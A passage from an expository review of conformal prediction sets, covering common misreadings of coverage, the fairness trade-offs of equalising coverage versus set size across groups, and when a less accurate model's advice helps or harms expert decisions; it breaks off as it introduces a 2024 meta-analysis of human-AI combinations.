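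Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* collects misconceptions from medical papers, including a *Nature Medicine* commentary's description of conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". Even *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, by Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), introduces the guarantee as holding "for any new patient case", although it mentions the limits a few paragraphs later. That phrase is correct for a patient drawn at random, but not for one whom the doctor has already examined.

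More careful wording is not hard to write. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of methods for retinal disease screening, reports that conformal prediction raised one model's coverage from almost zero to near the target, but warns that this alone doesn't "guarantee reliable predictions for individual patients". These examples show that loose wording gets published, but not how common it is or how many readers it misleads.

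### Labels on and off the list

People may also wrongly assume that the model has ruled out every label it leaves off the list. A 90% target allows one set in ten to omit the true label, and in the clinic's hard cases three in ten do. A label can also narrowly miss the cutoff, as when a condition scores 0.19 against a softmax threshold of 0.20.

This misreading is especially dangerous when a doctor uses the prediction set to rule out one serious condition. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 stroke patients have bleeding in the brain, and that the sets omit bleeding for all 50. If the sets include the correct diagnosis for everyone else, coverage is 95%, which is above a 90% target. A doctor who ruled out bleeding whenever it was missing from the set would give a clot-dissolving drug to all 50. Vovk showed how to prevent this by calibrating separately for each label, which guarantees the stated coverage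 among patients who have a bleed. This method requires enough past patients with bleeding to calibrate on.

Another mistake is to treat the labels on the list as equally likely. Someone who sees three conditions and "90%" may give each a probability of 30%. But the model may assign one condition a much higher probability than the others, and the probabilities of the three conditions in this particular set need not add up to 90%.

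### Short sets and hard cases

Set size measures the model's uncertainty, but people can easily take a short set as a sign of an easy case. A model can be confidently wrong, and in the worse of the two yes-or-no systems that Mehrtens and colleagues imagined, every one-label set was wrong.

A user who acts only on short sets faces a milder form of the same problem. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage among sets chosen for being informative may be much lower than the stated rate. If half of a clinic's sets contain one label and are right 85% of the time, and the other half are longer and are right 95% of the time, overall coverage is 90%. A doctor who rechecks only the longer sets therefore gets 85% coverage on the sets she leaves unchecked.

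Hagos and Lundström (2026), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, tested whether prediction sets are larger for images that people disagree about. They used four collections in which between five and fifty people had labelled each image, and counted the different labels each image received. They trained eight networks on each collection, built sets with three versions of conformal prediction, and measured the correlation between set size and the number of different human labels. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rank the images identically, and 0 would mean no relationship.

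| Images | Range of correlations |
|---|---|
| Aerial and satellite scenes (MLRSNet) | −0.03 to 0.07 |
| Small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10H) | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Facial expressions (FER+) | 0.17 to 0.41 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet-ReaL) | 0.32 to 0.36 |

All of these associations are moderate at best, but part of the weakness may come from the measures. If one careless person among fifty picks a different label, the count of labels rises as much as it would if opinion were evenly split between two labels. On CIFAR-10H, the networks were about 94% accurate, so most sets probably contained a single label, which leaves little variation in set size to compare with other measures.

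Hagos and Lundström also measured coverage separately for each set size. The usual summary is the lowest coverage in any size group. For facial expressions it averaged about 90%, close to the overall figure. For everyday photographs, overall coverage was between 90% and 94%, but the lowest group averaged 23%, 6% and zero with the three versions of the method. Good overall coverage can therefore hide a set size at which the sets almost always miss the correct answer. This doesn't show that most users would meet badly covered sets, because a group with only a few images, or only empty sets, could produce such a low figure.

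*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that softmax scores can't capture uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and that nobody has formally worked out how set size relates to ambiguity in the data. A model that has never seen a rare kind of lesion may confidently match it to a common one and return a set containing only the wrong diagnosis. Set size still gives some information about difficulty, since cases with larger sets tended to be harder for people too in the experiments with volunteers. A small set therefore makes an easy case more likely, but it isn't good evidence that a particular case is easy.

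### New populations and small calibration sets

The guarantee may not hold when the population changes, though some users may expect it to. If a specialist hospital with equal numbers of easy and hard lesions adopts the 1,000-patient clinic's system, coverage drops to 82.5%, the average of 95% and 70%, even though only the mix of lesions has changed. Bellotti and Zhao give a lending example in which a bank builds a credit model on card holders who are mostly older men and applies it to younger applicants, more of whom are women. Populations also drift over time, even at one hospital.

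Hullman describes two mistaken reasons for thinking that conformal prediction is safe from such changes. The method's score compares a possible label with the model's output for a new case, but some papers describe it as a measure of how strange the case is. An unfamiliar lesion can get a low score if the model is confident about it. Other papers cite newer methods that cope with changes in population, but don't mention that the user must first specify which changes to allow for.

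*Propensity-sliced conformal prediction for conditional randomized trials and observational studies* (2024) reports a proof that, when the mix of inputs changes in an unknown way, no assumption-free method can both keep its coverage and give sets narrow enough to be useful. If the specialist hospital knew how its mix of patients differed from the clinic's, it could restore 90% coverage by giving hard lesions more weight in the calibration. Not every change breaks coverage. A reader who works with health insurance claims replied to Hullman that coverage had stayed very good over long periods, including through the Covid pandemic. This is only an anecdote, but it is a reason to measure coverage after a change instead of assuming that it has failed.

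Another misreading is that any calibration sample will do. The guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, but only in that coverage averages at least 90% over many possible sets. Kladny and colleagues point out that a hospital will typically calibrate once and use the result for every patient, so the coverage from that one sample is what matters.

One test used images of colon tissue in nine categories. With only ten calibration images and a target of 90%, coverage fell below 85% in 19% of calibrations. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

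A short calculation gives almost the same answer. With ten calibration cases, the position of the threshold is 11 × 0.90 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores come from the lowest 85% of scores in the population. The chance of that is 0.85 to the power of ten, or about 20%. Vovk's general formula, which uses the binomial distribution, gives a chance of about 11% with 50 cases and 1.5% with 200.

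Two hundred cases of a rare disease can be hard to find. In one of the skin-lesion collections that Bhattacharyya and colleagues used, the rarest of the eight conditions made up about 1% of the images. Their calibration set of 1,488 images would therefore have contained about 15 examples of it, too few to set a reliable threshold for that condition alone.

A designer can also choose a stricter guarantee, under which the calibration set in use will, with high probability, give coverage at or above the target. In *Conformal Structured Prediction* (2024), coverage under the ordinary guarantee averaged close to the target, so some runs fell short, while coverage under the stricter one was above the target in almost every run. The paper recommends the stricter guarantee where a deployed model must meet its stated rate, though the extra coverage generally requires longer lists.

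Hullman also criticises papers that dismiss conformal prediction as a whole because its simplest version guarantees coverage only on average, even though other versions offer guarantees for each label or for chosen groups.

### How a misreading changes a decision

A misreading does harm only if it changes what someone does. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways a person might act on a prediction set, and their small example shows how much these can differ. It has three possible states, A, B and C, which could be diseases. Before seeing the set, a doctor gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The model then returns the set {B, C} with 95% coverage.

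One kind of reader gives the listed diseases, B and C, a total probability of 0.95 and keeps their original proportions. B was twice as likely as C, so B gets 0.63, C gets 0.32, and A, which isn't listed, gets the remaining 0.05. Another kind splits the probability evenly, giving B and C 0.50 each and A nothing. A cautious reader ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst result across the listed diseases is least bad.

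The best-informed reader of the set {B, C} knows how often past patients who got this set had each disease. Suppose the model returned it for 100 of 1,000 past patients, and 20 of those 100 had A, 30 had B and 50 had C. The set included the true disease for 80 of the 100 patients, so its coverage is only 80%. Overall coverage can still be 95% if the other 900 sets missed the true disease just 30 times.

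To see what each reader would do, suppose the doctor can either treat for one of the diseases or order a test that always identifies the patient's disease. The losses below are also invented. Missing A is the worst mistake, and the test has a loss of 3 whichever disease the patient has.

| Action | Cost if A | Cost if B | Cost if C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Treat for B | 20 | 0 | 4 |
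| Treat for C | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Order the test | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each reader then chooses the action they expect to have the lowest loss. The last column gives the average loss from that choice for the 100 patients with this set.

| Reader | Belief in A, B and C | Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no set | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | Order the test | 3 |
| Rescales prior beliefs | 0.05, 0.63, 0.32 | Treat for B | 6 |
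| Splits belief evenly | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | Treat for B | 6 |
| Minimises the worst case | None used | Order the test | 3 |
| Knows the past counts | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | Order the test | 3 |

Seeing the set doubles the cost for two of the readers, who would otherwise have ordered the test. The one who rescales mistakenly applies the average miss rate of 5% to a set that misses A 20% of the time. This doctor would have ordered the test after giving A any probability above about 9%.

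The cautious reader makes the right choice here partly by luck. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and colleagues that the cautious reader's rule is the best one for someone who knows only the coverage rate and wants to limit losses in all but the worst 5% of cases. But the rule ignores any disease that isn't on the list. If the loss from testing were 5 instead of 3, the cautious reader would treat for B, because the worst loss among the listed diseases would then be 4. The average loss would be 6, because some patients have A, which isn't on the list.

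When all mistakes are equally serious, a doctor who misreads the set in these ways can still do better than one without it. If the doctor only had to name the disease, someone without the set would say A and be right for 20 of the 100 patients. The reader who rescales would say B and be right for 30, and one who guessed evenly between B and C would be right for about 40. The best choice, C, would be right for 50. The misreadings do harm when a decision depends on how likely the unlisted labels are, as it often does in medicine.

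Few people could learn the past counts from experience. Three diseases allow seven different non-empty sets, but 20 allow more than a million, and most would appear too rarely for a useful count. Real doctors also examine the patient, which can correct a mistaken belief about the set. Hullman and colleagues describe a less literal reader, who also takes seriously the labels that resemble those on the list, as some volunteers in the ImageNet study may have done. This gives some protection when the right label is missing, provided that it resembles the labels listed.

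### Do people misread coverage in practice?

The closest evidence concerns confidence intervals. Researchers compute a confidence interval from a sample to estimate an unknown quantity, using a method that captures the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval, just as coverage describes the method that produces prediction sets rather than any single set.

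In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014) asked 120 researchers and 442 students in psychology whether six statements about a 95% confidence interval for a mean, running from 0.1 to 0.4, were true. One was that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying between 0.1 and 0.4. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, only about 2% of respondents recognised that all six were false by the standard definition. People with more experience did no better (the correlation between experience and performance was 0.04). In a Spanish replication, between roughly 50% and 80% of first-year students accepted each false statement.

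Critics blamed the questionnaire for at least part of this. Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, suggested that respondents might have understood some statements in an unusual but correct sense. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the questionnaire's design could have produced the result, and ran a new version with two correct statements added. The objection is reasonable because anyone who tends to agree with what they read will look confused on a form with no true statements.

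In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied to Miller and Ulrich that there was no evidence in the data that respondents had the unusual readings in mind. They also argued that those readings face the reference class problem. One interval belongs to many collections of intervals, which may have different success rates, so it isn't clear which rate applies to it.

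Prediction sets have the same problem in a more practical form. A patient with a hard lesion belongs both to the clinic's 1,000 patients, with 90% coverage, and to the 200 with hard lesions, with 70%. The argument about confidence intervals is partly about what "probability" may mean, but anyone could measure the clinic's 20-point gap by checking the sets against confirmed diagnoses.

The questionnaire results may not carry over to people who use prediction sets. Respondents judged abstract statements about an unknown mean whose value they would never learn. People who use prediction sets often learn the true label, so they could notice that the sets fail more often on hard cases even if they cannot define coverage. But a doctor who learns the outcome months later, or never, may not notice this.

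No study has turned up in which researchers asked users of conformal sets what they think the coverage figure means or how often they expect sets to fail on hard cases, so the harm from misreading coverage is inferred rather than measured. The trial by Cresswell and colleagues comes closest, because participants saw the coverage figure alongside each set. Their adoption rates nearly matched that figure, but only on average, and this doesn't show what they thought it meant.

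## Does guaranteeing coverage for every group make outcomes fairer?

If a clinic's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of one group of patients and 70% of another, the clinic can calibrate each group separately so that the figure is 90% for both. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. The designer divides the cases into groups in advance, and the program compares each possible label for a new case only with calibration scores from the same group. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the groups can depend on the input, the label or both, so calibrating separately for each diagnosis is one version of the method. The debate about fairness concerns groups of people, such as men and women or different age bands.

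### Why one group's lists grow and the other's shrink

Suppose that the 200 hard lesions in the dermatology clinic all belong to patients over 65. With one threshold for everyone, a condition enters the list if its softmax is at least 0.20. The true conditions of older patients often score lower than that, which is why their coverage is only 70%. To raise it to 90%, the clinic has to admit conditions with a lower softmax, say 0.05. Younger patients have more coverage than they need, so their cutoff can rise, say to 0.40. Here is the effect on one patient from each group:

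| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax of A, B, C and D | 0.62, 0.25, 0.09, 0.04 | 0.50, 0.28, 0.14, 0.08 |
| List with a shared cutoff | A, B | A, B |
| List with separate cutoffs | A | A, B, C, D |

The younger patient's list now has one condition, while the older patient's has all four and so rules nothing out. Across the clinic, the sets miss the true diagnosis for 80 of the 800 younger patients, up from 40, and 20 of the 200 older ones, down from 60. The total is 100 either way. Separate calibration has moved misses from older patients to younger ones, which required longer lists, but the model is no better at diagnosing older patients.

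Small groups can get wider prediction sets than they need, because coverage can exceed the target by more when there are fewer calibration cases. In the survey data used by *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), average coverage with a 90% target can be as high as 93.0% for the smallest group, with 32 people, and 90.3% for the largest, with 355. Gao, Gilbert and Han (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Efficiency in Conformal Inference*, warn that calibrating by group often gives under-represented groups excessively wide sets because they have too little data.

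Equal coverage became the usual standard of fairness for conformal prediction after Romano, Barber and colleagues proposed it as "equalized coverage" in *With Malice Towards None* (2019). They predicted an interval for how much medical care each of 15,656 Americans would use. With one shared calibration, every interval was 2.91 units long on a logarithmic scale, and coverage was 92.0% for non-white people and 87.1% for white people. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to about 90% for both, but the average interval shrank to 2.74 for non-white people and grew to 3.15 for white people, whose use of care was harder to predict.

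### A trial with 600 people

These results describe the intervals and leave open whether anyone would make fairer decisions with them. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, put this to the test in a preregistered randomised trial with three tasks:

- **FACET:** name the occupation of a person in a photograph, shown for one second, from 20 options. The groups were the apparent ages of the people pictured (younger, middle, older or unknown).
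- **BiosBias:** name the occupation of the subject of a short biography from ten options. The groups were women and men.
- **RAVDESS:** name the emotion in an actor's voice from eight options. The groups were again women and men.

The researchers recruited 200 people for each task and assigned 50 to each of four conditions. People in one condition saw no prediction sets. Those in the other three saw ordinary conformal sets, sets with equal coverage for each group, or "average-k" sets, which use a single softmax cutoff chosen to give a particular average length. All three kinds of set had about 90% coverage. Each person answered 50 questions, for 30,000 responses in total. Participants could choose any label, including those outside the set.

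Disparate impact here means that the sets improve participants' accuracy more for some groups than for others. The groups are the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants who judged them. Cresswell and colleagues measured disparate impact using odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If participants are right 60% of the time for both groups without sets, and sets raise this to 70% for one group and 65% for the other, the odds rise from 1.50 to 2.33 and 1.86. Dividing the new odds by the old gives an odds ratio of 1.56 for the first group and 1.24 for the second. The ratio of these odds ratios is 1.26, and a value of 1 would mean that both groups benefited equally.

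The table compares ordinary sets with equal-coverage sets. Each gap is the largest difference between any two groups. The last column gives the largest ratio of odds ratios, adjusted for question difficulty.

| Task | Coverage gap (points) | Gap in average set size (labels) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACET | 11.4 → 2.6 | 0.75 → 3.16 | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| BiosBias | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
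| RAVDESS | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Equalising coverage worked as intended, but in all three tasks it made the sets' lengths and benefits less equal across groups. For FACET, the gap in accuracy gains between the most-helped and least-helped age groups grew from 3.2 to 6.3 percentage points.

The odds ratios don't establish whether any group ended up worse off than with no sets. The clearest sign of possible harm is in the older group in FACET, whose odds ratio fell from 1.08 with ordinary sets to 0.91 with equal-coverage sets. A ratio below 1 means that people did worse with the sets than without them. Neither figure is statistically significant, however, so the trial doesn't establish that equal coverage harmed this group. Cresswell and colleagues report in their appendix that only 91 of the 1,400 test photographs were of older people, so a typical participant would have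 seen about three.

In the other two tasks, every group's odds ratio stayed above 1. With equal-coverage sets, the ratio for women's biographies rose from 1.46 to 1.91, while the ratio for men's fell from 1.63 to 1.44. All four figures are statistically significant. The benefit became less equal, but women's gain grew by more than men's shrank. This outcome is worse if fairness means equal gains, but not if it means the largest gains that leave no group worse off than it was without the sets.

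The measure also ignores whether prediction sets widen or narrow an existing gap in accuracy. If sets helped most with the groups that people found hardest, they would narrow the gap but still count as having disparate impact. In FACET the gap did widen, because the sets helped most with younger people, whom the model already classified best.

The evidence that equal coverage made outcomes less fair comes from three separate tasks, which all had the same result, as the researchers had predicted. But if equalising coverage had no effect, all three ratios would still rise by chance about one time in eight. The largest ratio can never be less than 1, so chance differences between groups push it up, especially with four groups. Cresswell and colleagues present the largest ratio as a descriptive statistic.

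The two kinds of set differed in their penalty on long sets as well as in their thresholds. The researchers tuned each kind separately to keep the sets short, and for RAVDESS this gave a penalty of 10.49 for ordinary sets and 0.43 for equal-coverage sets. With a penalty as high as 10.49 and an average of fewer than two labels per set, no ordinary set could contain more than three labels. This limit may have kept set sizes similar for men and women, so some of the rise from 1.01 to 1.28 could come from the tuning.

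### Is set size the cause?

Cresswell and colleagues then looked for what made the benefits unequal. For each of the nine combinations of task and set type, they compared the group that gained most with the group that gained least. Unequal benefit was related to differences in average set size and in how often a group got a one-label set, but it showed no clear relationship with differences in coverage. With ordinary sets in RAVDESS, for example, coverage differed by about four points between men and women, but their sets were about the same size and they gained almost equally.

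This fits the earlier finding that people do best with short lists, especially those with one label. But it is a correlation across nine points, and one of them is an exception. In BiosBias, the average-k sets differed in average length by only 0.01 labels between women and men, but the ratio for these sets was 1.34, slightly higher than with equal-coverage sets, so equal average length doesn't ensure equal benefit.

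No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with human participants. *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it shares two authors with the original trial and used language models instead of people. Equal-coverage sets again gave less equal benefits than ordinary sets in all three tasks, but the sizes of the effects differed greatly from those in humans. The largest ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.08 for BiosBias and from 1.11 to 1.79 for RAVDESS. Researchers can therefore use language models to help choose which methods to test on people, but not to reliably estimate how large the effects would be.

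Liu and colleagues also added a task on predicting income and compared five ways of building sets. In all four tasks, benefits tended to be more equal under methods with a smaller gap between groups in set size, and less equal under methods with a smaller gap in coverage. Each trend rests on only five methods, and methods that narrowed one gap usually widened the other, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two gaps.

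### What equal set sizes would cost

Based on the correlation, Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing the average set size across groups, or how often each group gets a one-label set, instead of equalizing coverage. They did not test a condition designed to do either, so their trial supports the recommendation only indirectly.

A designer usually can't give groups both equal coverage and equal set sizes. *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, including Cresswell, 2026) proves this for a common situation, where the group that needs a looser cutoff to reach the coverage target already gets longer lists under a shared cutoff. Loosening that group's cutoff makes its lists even longer. In the clinic, suppose that older patients' lists averaged three labels under the shared cutoff and younger patients' averaged two. To equalise them, the clinic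 could shorten the older patients' lists, which would push their coverage below 70%. Or it could pad the younger patients' lists with conditions that are nearly always wrong, which would make those lists worse.

How much coverage a group loses depends on how differently the model treats the groups. For FACET, Gao and colleagues found that coverage was typically 0.8 percentage points from the 90% target with a shared threshold. Equalising set size moved coverage about 2.0 points from the level that separate calibration gives. For biographies, the shift was only 0.2 points because their model was so accurate that most sets had one label. In a simulation with eight invented groups, one group lost 83 points of coverage.

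Both standards also compare averages, which can mislead. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) equalised coverage between men and women in a collection of biographies, but coverage within occupations still differed by up to 16 percentage points. Adjusting the scores cut the largest gap to nine points and barely lengthened the average list. Women could also have shorter lists than men overall, because more of them work in occupations that are easy to identify, yet have longer lists within each occupation. Equalising the overall averages would then lengthen women's lists further.

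Liu and colleagues suggest grouping labels of similar difficulty and calibrating each group separately. Everyone then faces the same cutoffs, and the program doesn't need to know a person's age or sex, which the law sometimes forbids decision-makers to use. In their tests with language models, this gave a good balance between equal benefits and overall accuracy. Another method, which limits set size directly, gave the most equal benefits in two of the four tasks but improved accuracy less in every task.

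### Who might still want equal coverage

Romano and colleagues anticipated the complaint that unequal interval lengths are themselves unfair. They replied that long intervals show the decision-maker that the model's predictions are less certain for a group, and may prompt someone to collect more data or find better measurements. Shortening those intervals to match other groups' would hide the problem. This is a good argument for a hospital deciding whether to buy or improve a model, but it is less helpful to a doctor who has to make a diagnosis today with an uninformative list.

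Researchers still use equal coverage as a fairness standard. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) calls it a "pragmatic compromise", since coverage for every individual is impossible without further assumptions. Working independently of Cresswell's team, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) found in *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* that reducing a model's uncertainty can conflict with achieving the right coverage for each group. They studied the models and did not examine how people use the sets.

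The better standard depends on how people use the sets. The trial asked participants to name one label and treated all mistakes as equally serious, which favours small sets. Suppose instead that a nurse in the clinic sends a patient home whenever the set contains no cancer. A cancer missing from the set then means a missed diagnosis, while a larger set mostly means an unnecessary biopsy. If all 200 older patients had cancer, the nurse could send up to 60 of them home untreated under the shared cutoff, but at most 20 with separate calibration. Older patients would then have good reason to prefer equal coverage, even with larger sets.

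## What happens when the model is less accurate than its user?

A dermatologist who diagnoses 90% of lesions correctly might work with a model whose top answer is right only 70% of the time. The model's advice can still raise the dermatologist's accuracy, but only if they accept its correct suggestions far more readily than its wrong ones.

### The break-even point

The calculation is easiest with a single suggested diagnosis. Suppose the dermatologist and the model make independent mistakes, so that the dermatologist is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong. Out of 1,000 lesions, the results are:

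| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 630 | 270 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 70 | 30 |

When the dermatologist and the model are both wrong, following the model only replaces one mistake with another. If the dermatologist also never changes an answer that matches the model's, the advice can correct them in 70 cases and mislead them in 270.

Let h be the person's unaided accuracy and m the model's accuracy. Let g be the rate at which the person accepts good advice, meaning a right answer that would correct a mistake, and let b be the rate at which they give up a right answer for a wrong one. The advice then changes accuracy by

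(1 − h) × m × g − h × (1 − m) × b.

For the dermatologist, this is 0.07g − 0.27b, which is positive only if g is more than about 3.9 times b. In general, the required ratio of g to b is the person's odds of being right divided by the model's, here 9 divided by 2.33.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and estimates both acceptance rates. It analyses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in 20% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. They were 1.7 times as likely to accept good advice as bad.

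That was enough to help on average, because the AI was right in 77% of cases. But the dermatologist would correct 24 mistakes per 1,000 lesions and make 54 new ones, lowering accuracy from 90% to 87%. At these acceptance rates, someone with 90% accuracy would need a model that is right about 84% of the time to break even.

Being more sceptical of all advice would limit the damage but wouldn't produce a gain. Berger and colleagues distinguish between a person's willingness to take advice and their ability to tell good advice from bad. In their model, someone with the ability implied by the 34% and 20% figures would have to accept fewer than one good suggestion in 200 to reach a ratio of 3.9. To gain much from the 70% model, the dermatologist would have to be better at recognising its mistakes.

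### When both make the same mistakes

People and models often find the same cases hard, so their mistakes are seldom fully independent. The more often they are wrong together, the fewer mistakes the model can correct. The next table keeps the dermatologist at 90% and the model at 70%, and changes only how often both are wrong:

| Both wrong, per 1,000 | Model could correct | Model could mislead | Required ratio of g to b |
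|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 3.0 |
| 30 (independent) | 70 | 270 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 40 | 240 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | Advice cannot help |

A weaker model is therefore most useful when it makes mistakes on different cases from the person. Even in the best case here, though, the dermatologist must be three times as likely to accept good advice as bad advice.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when people don't know how good the AI is. They proved that if the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some cautious way of combining their forecasts is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, that guarantee is possible only when the person's forecasts are noisy enough, so an accurate person has less room to use the AI safely.

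Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.96 on a general forecasting benchmark and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. On the experiments, the human forecasts were clearly more accurate, and adding the AI's forecasts with the cautious formula cut the remaining squared error by about 3%.

Prompting the AI to reason against the obvious answer made its forecasts of those experiments less accurate. But it also turned the correlation negative, to −0.34, and combining the forecasts then cut the error by about 6%. The less accurate forecasts were more useful because their errors were different. A formula combined the forecasts, so the result doesn't show that people could get the same gain by reading them.

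In medicine, the errors of people and AI systems may differ more. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes.

### When the expert's answer is not on the list

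Prediction sets make it harder to compare a model's accuracy with its user's, because even a weak model can reach 90% coverage if its sets are large enough. A person who sees "90% coverage" may therefore think the model is more accurate than it is.

Take an expert who is right 95% of the time and receives sets with 90% coverage, again with independent errors:

| | Set contains the true label | Set omits it |
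|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 855 | 95 |
| Expert wrong | 45 | 5 |

In 95 of the 1,000 cases, the expert's answer is right but isn't in the set. The expert is wrong in another 50 cases. Even if the set excludes all 50 wrong answers, the expert is right in 95 of the 145 cases where their answer isn't in the set, or just over 65%. If the set includes half of the wrong answers, the figure rises to 79%.

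Someone who misreads the coverage rate would reach the opposite conclusion. In the example from Hullman and colleagues, the reader who rescales prior beliefs would give the expert's unlisted diagnosis at most a 10% chance of being right, when the true figure is at least 65%. That reader would almost ignore the expert's diagnosis, which is also strong evidence.

If the expert always chose from the list, their accuracy would fall from 95% to 90% at best. Even if they picked the right label whenever it was listed, they would lose 95 right answers and correct only 45 mistakes.

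Always switching to a listed label lowers the expert's accuracy even when the sets and the expert tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the sets also omit the true label in all 50 cases that the expert gets wrong. The expert's unlisted answers may then be right only half the time, but switching cannot correct the wrong ones, because the right label isn't on the list. The expert's accuracy after switching is still at most 90%. In general, anyone whose unaided accuracy is higher than the coverage rate becomes less accurate by always switching.

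A less accurate person should give the same set more weight. Someone who is right 60% of the time would have a right answer outside the set in 60 cases per 1,000, and could have a wrong answer outside it in as many as 400. As few as 13% of their answers outside the set could then be right, which would be a good reason to reconsider them. Even the expert might sensibly re-examine the lesion when the set omits their diagnosis, as long as they don't treat the omission as proof of a mistake.

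### Weaker models in the experiments

In Cresswell and colleagues' task using photographs of objects, the model's top answer was right 83.3% of the time. People without help were more accurate than that, and the model's conformal sets still helped them.

The researchers then replaced the model with a smaller one whose top answer was right only 61.1% of the time, and recruited 100 new people to use its top-3 lists or conformal sets. The target coverage fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. People did much better with conformal sets from the stronger model than with those from the weaker one, but the choice of model mattered less for top-3 lists. The stronger model produced more conformal sets with a single label, while top-3 lists always contained three.

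People also chose answers from the weaker model's sets less often, at a rate that again stayed close to the coverage they had been told to expect. This suggests that users can adjust to a weaker model if they know how often its sets miss the correct answer. The comparison shows that a better model makes sets more useful, but Cresswell and colleagues don't claim that the weaker model's sets left people worse off than having no sets. They ran the weaker-model groups after the main trial, so they did not randomise people between the two models.

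Clearer evidence of harm comes from the original, stronger model. Its accuracy varied more across the 20 kinds of object than that of unaided people, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points compared with 7.8. The model did poorly on bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and cellphones, and for these objects people with conformal sets tended to be less accurate than people without help. The sets tended to help with backpacks, books, candles and several other objects, for which the model was more accurate than unaided people. For these objects, people with sets were sometimes more accurate than both the model and unaided people.

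Despite the average gain in this task, people therefore did worse on some kinds of object. These results are exploratory, and Cresswell and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. Each group gave about 250 answers per kind of object, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is what the break-even formula predicts if people trust the model about equally on every kind of object.

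The distorted photographs that Zhang and colleagues used were far harder for their model. They divided the hardest ones into two groups of ten by the size of their conformal sets:

| | Smaller sets (average 30 labels) | Larger sets (average 91 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| **How often the display held the true label** | | |
| Top answer | 0% | 10% |
| Top-10 list | 60% | 20% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 90% |
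| **How often people were right** | | |
| No help | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top-10 list | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

On the photographs with larger sets, top-10 lists cut people's accuracy by 22 percentage points. The 95% uncertainty ranges were 47–58% without help and 25–34% with the list. Showing people the model's top answer also lowered their accuracy, but by less. Conformal sets gave people 91 labels to look through and made almost no difference to their accuracy.

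Conformal sets nearly doubled people's accuracy on the photographs with smaller sets, even though the model's top answer was wrong on all of them. A model can therefore provide a useful list even when its top answer is much less accurate than its user's. Unaided people found the photographs with larger sets easier, so set size was a poor guide here to how much help they needed.

Top-10 lists seem to do damage because they often omit the true label, not because people rely on them more. The conformal sets still contained the true label for nine in ten photographs, while the top-10 lists contained it for only two in ten of the photographs with larger conformal sets. Among people with top-10 lists, 25% took every answer for the distorted photographs from the list, compared with 48% of those with conformal sets.

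The conformal sets were not guaranteed to perform so well, because the distortions broke the exchangeability assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that coverage was typically closer to 80% with other selections of distorted images. If it had fallen to 20%, the conformal sets might have misled people as badly as the top-10 lists did. Each figure in the table also rests on only ten photographs, and the uncertainty ranges account for differences between participants but not for the choice of photographs. Even so, Zhang and colleagues suggest it may be better to show no predictions for very hard, unfamiliar images that need large sets.

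### Why a weaker model often helps anyway

A large review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), seems to contradict these warnings. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

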